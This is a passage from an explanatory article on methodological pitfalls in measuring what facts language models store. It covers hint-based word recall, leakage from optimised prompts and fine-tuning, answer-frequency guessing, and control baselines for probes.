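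Factual priming may also explain why models produced so many facts in WikiProfile's encoding test. The beginning of an article is a list of related facts, much like the one Gemini wrote about the kings of Nepal. When thinking, a model can generate some of that context itself.

### Words that models recognise but can't name

Sometimes a much smaller hint is enough. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The researchers gave the models definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words and asked for the words. They counted a failure only if none of 21 attempts produced an acceptable answer. The models failed on 15 to 29% of the English words and 57 to 72% of the Chinese words, which the researchers had chosen to be harder.

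One definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations without seeking input from others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times, but it picked "unilateralism" from four options in every order the researchers tried. When they told it the word began with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts. It never produced the word in 20 other attempts without the hint, or in 20 with a wrong letter.

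The same hint worked for many of the other failures. These are the shares of failed words that the models produced in a further round of 20 attempts:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The first row is the proper baseline because models recover some words just by trying again. The correct hint added 50 points over that baseline in English and 30 in Chinese. The gain was still 50.5 points on the English items that human annotators judged to have a single right answer, where the letter could not have helped merely by showing which of several fitting words the researchers wanted. Telling the models to reason step by step, with no hint, added 31 points in English over the same number of ordinary attempts, but only about 6 in Chinese.

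A first letter also narrows the search, so a model could go through the stored words that begin with "u" until one fits the definition. Xia and colleagues tested the effect of such hints. When the letter belonged to an invented word, the models never produced that word in 1,600 English cases. When it belonged to a real but wrong word, they sometimes produced that word, but they produced the right answer two to three times as often when given its first letter. In English, they still favoured the right answer over wrong words that fitted the definition equally well, though this result comes from only 44 items. In Chinese, they showed no such preference. The researchers say they can't tell direct recall from a narrowed search. In both cases, the word must come from the model's weights, because the hint contains only one letter of it.

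Recognition was weaker evidence. Among the failures with a clear result in the multiple-choice test, the models recognised about 11 English words for every one they didn't. But when the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong word that roughly fitted the definition, the models chose it in 28 to 41% of cases, so they could often pass by matching options to the definition. When the options were harder and the models also had to define the word correctly, the ratio fell to 3.9 to 1 in English and 1.7 to 1 in Chinese. Under the strictest way of counting, unrecognised Chinese words outnumbered recognised ones. Models may be able to answer WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions by the same kind of matching.

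Asking the models about their own knowledge didn't help either. They could reply that they felt they knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, but they gave this reply about as often for words they failed to recognise as for words they recognised.

The first-letter hint also rarely helped outside vocabulary. On 300 other items, including arithmetic, it brought out only 2.0% of the missing answers, compared with 63% for English words. The word experiments therefore show that a model can fail 21 times to produce something it has stored, but they don't show that a first letter would help Gemini 3 Pro recall the facts it missed.

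## Can a test teach or guess the facts it claims to find?

A test can overestimate as well as underestimate how many facts a model has stored. The risk of overestimating is greatest when the test involves training, as fine-tuning, probes and optimised prompts do, because the training examples themselves contain information.

Suppose researchers invent 1,000 people, half of whom work in New York. They tune a model on questions about where 500 of these people work, then test it on the other 500. No one in the test appears in the tuning questions, but a model that has learned only to answer "New York" every time will still score about 50% without knowing anything about the people.

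Now suppose the model had really stored the work city of 30% of the people. Before tuning, it answers most questions in the wrong form and scores 5%. After tuning, it answers correctly for the people it knows and guesses "New York" for the rest. If k is the share it knows and b is the share of the most common answer,

score = k + (1 − k) · b = 0.30 + 0.70 · 0.50 = 65%

The first test understates this model's knowledge by 25 points, and the second overstates it by 35. Solving for k gives a correction:

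k = (score − b) / (1 − b)

This recovers the 30% only if the model always guesses the most common answer when it doesn't know, and if it knows as much about New Yorkers as about everyone else.

### Prompts that find facts in random weights

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found this problem in the fill-in-the-blank tests of BERT. Other researchers had already raised BERT's score on the LAMA facts by searching for better prompts. Zhong and colleagues developed a method called OptiPrompt. A model first turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers. OptiPrompt adjusts those numbers directly, instead of choosing words, until BERT completes as many training facts as possible. It uses up to 1,000 training facts per relation, none of them in the test, and does not change BERT's weights. It raised the smaller BERT model's score from 31.1% with hand-written prompts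 to 48.6%.

That would be a better lower bound on what BERT knows only if every right answer came from the model's weights, and the optimised numbers might have absorbed something from the training facts. To check, the researchers optimised prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights. It scored 19.9%, against 50.8% for the real BERT on the same, slightly reduced test set. Random weights hold no information about where anyone was born, so the copy's right answers must have come from the training facts used to optimise the prompts. Nearly all of them were the most common answer for the relation.

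A simple program that counted which words in a name go with which answers scored even higher, 24.6% on the full test. It learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

The random BERT never trains on documents, so its score measures what the test itself contributes. Jiang and colleagues' footnote discusses a different use of random weights. They were concerned that a network which starts from random weights and then trains on documents may score too low.

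BERT may also have stored facts that are easy to guess, so subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 would be too simple. Zhong and colleagues instead split LAMA into easy and hard facts. They called a fact easy if the word-counting program got it right, or if a BERT with random weights or random input embeddings got it right after fine-tuning on the training facts.

| Prompts | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
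|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Collected and reworded by Jiang, Xu and colleagues | 34.1% | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt, a program that searches for strings of words | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt's gain over the hand-written prompts shrinks from 11 points to 2.4 on hard facts, so most of it may come from guessing. OptiPrompt's gain falls by half, from 17.5 points to 8.7. The remaining gain still suggests that the hand-written prompts missed a good deal of what the model knows, although some hard facts may be guessable from patterns that the three controls didn't pick up.

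LAMA's questions about continents show both errors. They cover 975 places, 705 of them in Antarctica. BERT scored 25.4% with the hand-written prompt and 86.3% with OptiPrompt, while the random network scored 72.3% by always answering "Antarctica". The correction above puts BERT's real knowledge at (86.3 − 72.3) / (100 − 72.3), or about 51%. This agrees with its results on the 270 places outside Antarctica, where it got about 137 right with OptiPrompt and only 8 with the hand-written prompt. For Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, BERT completed the hand-written prompt with "Wales", which is true but isn't a continent, and answered "Antarctica" with OptiPrompt.

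A method that scores low on a network with random weights can still guess answers on a trained one. AutoPrompt got nothing right with random weights, probably because they make the search harder. On the trained BERT, it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. Its prompt for the position a person held included the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", and BERT completed it with "bishop" for everyone in the test.

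### Guesses that come from the wording

Even a prompt that nobody has optimised can suggest an answer. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second set of facts with the same 41 relations as LAMA, but made every answer to a relation equally common. The larger BERT model's score fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the new set. The five most common answers to a relation covered 48% of the LAMA facts and under 8% of the new ones, yet BERT's five most frequent predictions covered more than half of both sets. When the researchers blanked out the subject, leaving only "___ was born in ___", the distribution of BERT's predictions was often similar to that with the name included.

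This also casts doubt on some of the higher-scoring prompts. On questions about where people worked, the prompt "used to work in" scored 11.0%, while "was born in" scored 40.3%. The second prompt asks about birthplace, but the cities it elicits match the answer key more closely.

Cao and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that BERT mostly makes educated guesses. A program that always gave the most common answer would have scored only 1.7% on the evenly balanced facts, a tenth of BERT's score. Some of the drop may also have occurred because a balanced set contains more rare answers, which BERT has had less chance to learn.

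They also put solved examples in the prompt, which raised the LAMA score from 30.4% to 36.2%. The examples mainly helped BERT give the right type of answer. Among candidates of that type, such as cities, the correct one moved up the ranking in 33% of cases and down in 31%. This kind of help is harmless because it doesn't reveal which city is correct.

Giving a model text about the subject is riskier, because the model may get the answer from the text. Such text helped BERT when it contained the answer, and often still helped after the researchers masked the answer, mostly where BERT could reconstruct it from the remaining words. Calderon and Yona's encoding test is open to a similar objection because it supplies the beginning of an article.

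Both 2021 studies used models with at most about 330 million weights, and the researchers could only estimate the overall amount of guesswork. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) sorts individual completions. It counts a completion as exact recall only if the model is confident and no known shortcut, such as a name that hints at the answer, explains it.

### What tuning questions teach

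Fine-tuning can produce the same habits in much larger models. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023) tuned the 11-billion-weight T5 on 30,000 facts and tested it on other facts. They varied how closely the tuning answers matched the test answers. (Ghosal and colleagues' 2024 paper has almost the same title.)

| Answers in the tuning questions | Before tuning | With examples in the prompt | After tuning |
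|---|---|---|---|
| About as common as in the test | 35.2% | 47.0% | 51.9% |
| All equally common | 35.2% | 42.8% | 43.6% |
| None of them correct for any test question | 19.5% | 27.0% | 18.0% |

The first two rows use the same test and the same starting weights, but the tuned scores differ by 8 points. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how often each answer appeared in the tuning data. After tuning on data in which all answers were equally common, T5 answered with one of ten rarely mentioned places about six times as often as before, and the share of those answers that were correct fell from 47.9% to 14.4%.

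The last row uses a different test, in which tuning made T5 appear to know less than it did. On questions about birthplaces, tuning replaced a correct answer with a wrong place 60 times, and in 59 of those cases the wrong place came from the tuning questions. Tuning can therefore make the same model's score too high or too low, depending on which answers the researchers tuned it on.

Some of the gain in the first row was legitimate. T5 went from a wrong birthplace to the right one 115 times. In 90 of these cases it had first named the correct country, so tuning had taught it to give a city. But T5 may still have guessed the city, since a model that knows only that someone was born in England will often be right if it answers "London".

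### Random labels for probes

A probe can learn from its training examples too. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes had to predict the part of speech of each word, such as noun or verb, from ELMo's hidden states. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred. Nothing in ELMo's training could have taught it these labels, so a probe could get them right only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They defined

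selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes perform equally well on the real task, but the neural network could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real labels.

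Selectivity can also be misleading. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which gives a language model a learned prompt, reached 74.5% accuracy on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, still presents control tasks as the standard baseline for judging a probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses an adapted version with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model when copied into a direct answer. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels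 only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results had a higher AUC than their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

A simpler control shuffles all the training labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for 13 models, with a probe that sorts hidden states into three classes describing the evidence the model was given. Accuracy fell from 91% to 33%, or chance level, for Qwen3.5-27B and to about the same level for the other models.

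Passing this control does not show that a probe detects knowledge, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including shortcuts. If right answers tend to be longer than wrong ones, a probe that detects only length will also score well on real labels and fail on shuffled ones. Ruling this out requires comparing the probe with a predictor that has no access to the hidden states.

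Villuri and colleagues studied models that write out the conclusion of a logic problem. They built a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it looked complete. For Qwen3-4B, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.947, while the probe reached 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which can be spotted without looking inside the model. Grading answers by matching keywords made the probe look better than it was, because the probe partly learned to predict which answers would contain the keywords.

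Two other studies from late 2026 had similar results. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that hidden states predicted whether an answer would be right at most 3 points better than features of the question alone, a difference within the noise. One task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* depended on whether an identifier existed in a database. Knowing which identifier the question contained was enough to reach an AUC of 0.98 with Qwen.

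### What each safeguard rules out

| Safeguard | What it rules out | What can still inflate the score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on people or films that are absent from the tuning questions | The tuning questions supplied the answer directly | Common answers and telltale names |
| Comparing with a program that always gives the most common answer | That habit explains the whole score | Subtler patterns, such as Italian names and Italian cities |
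| Comparing with a predictor that sees only the question or the visible answer | The surface features it was given explain the score | Features that it wasn't given |
| Shuffling the labels | The probe memorises its examples, or the procedure leaks the answers | Real patterns that have nothing to do with knowledge |
| Repeating the test on random weights | The training examples are enough to produce the score | Shortcuts that only a trained model can exploit |
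| Inventing the facts | The model learned them in pre-training | Uneven answers, as with the New York employers |

Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies combined the first and last of these, but the most common answers still inflated the score on questions about the city where a person worked. Researchers who use real but obscure facts can check that the model doesn't already know them. Dai and colleagues asked each model 1,000 of their database questions before tuning, and the models answered between 3.8% and 6.0% correctly. For experiments on individual facts, they also discarded every fact that the model already answered correctly. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses made-up names for people, so that a name is less likely to hint at the answer.

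These safeguards help little when researchers tune a model on the facts they want to test. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that accuracy can rise whether tuning draws out an ability or teaches a new one. It proposes measuring how many bits of information about the task the weights gain during training, since teaching an ability should generally require more bits than drawing one out. However, a low figure wouldn't prove that the model already knew the facts, because a habit such as answering "New York" also takes very few bits to learn.

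Tuning can also partly teach a fact and partly reveal that the model already stored it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tuned a language model on medical terms paired with their identifier codes and measured how quickly it learned each pair. The model was fastest to learn codes that it had already stored but couldn't reliably produce. In such cases, tuning strengthens a weak link that was already there.

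Learned guesses probably explain little of what the standard recipe achieved with Llama-2 7B on the film articles. Tuning the model on questions about other films didn't raise its score without the articles those questions came from. If the questions had mainly taught the model common answers, they should have raised the score even without the articles. The model may still have learned some guesses from pre-training or from the few questions mixed into its continued pre-training.
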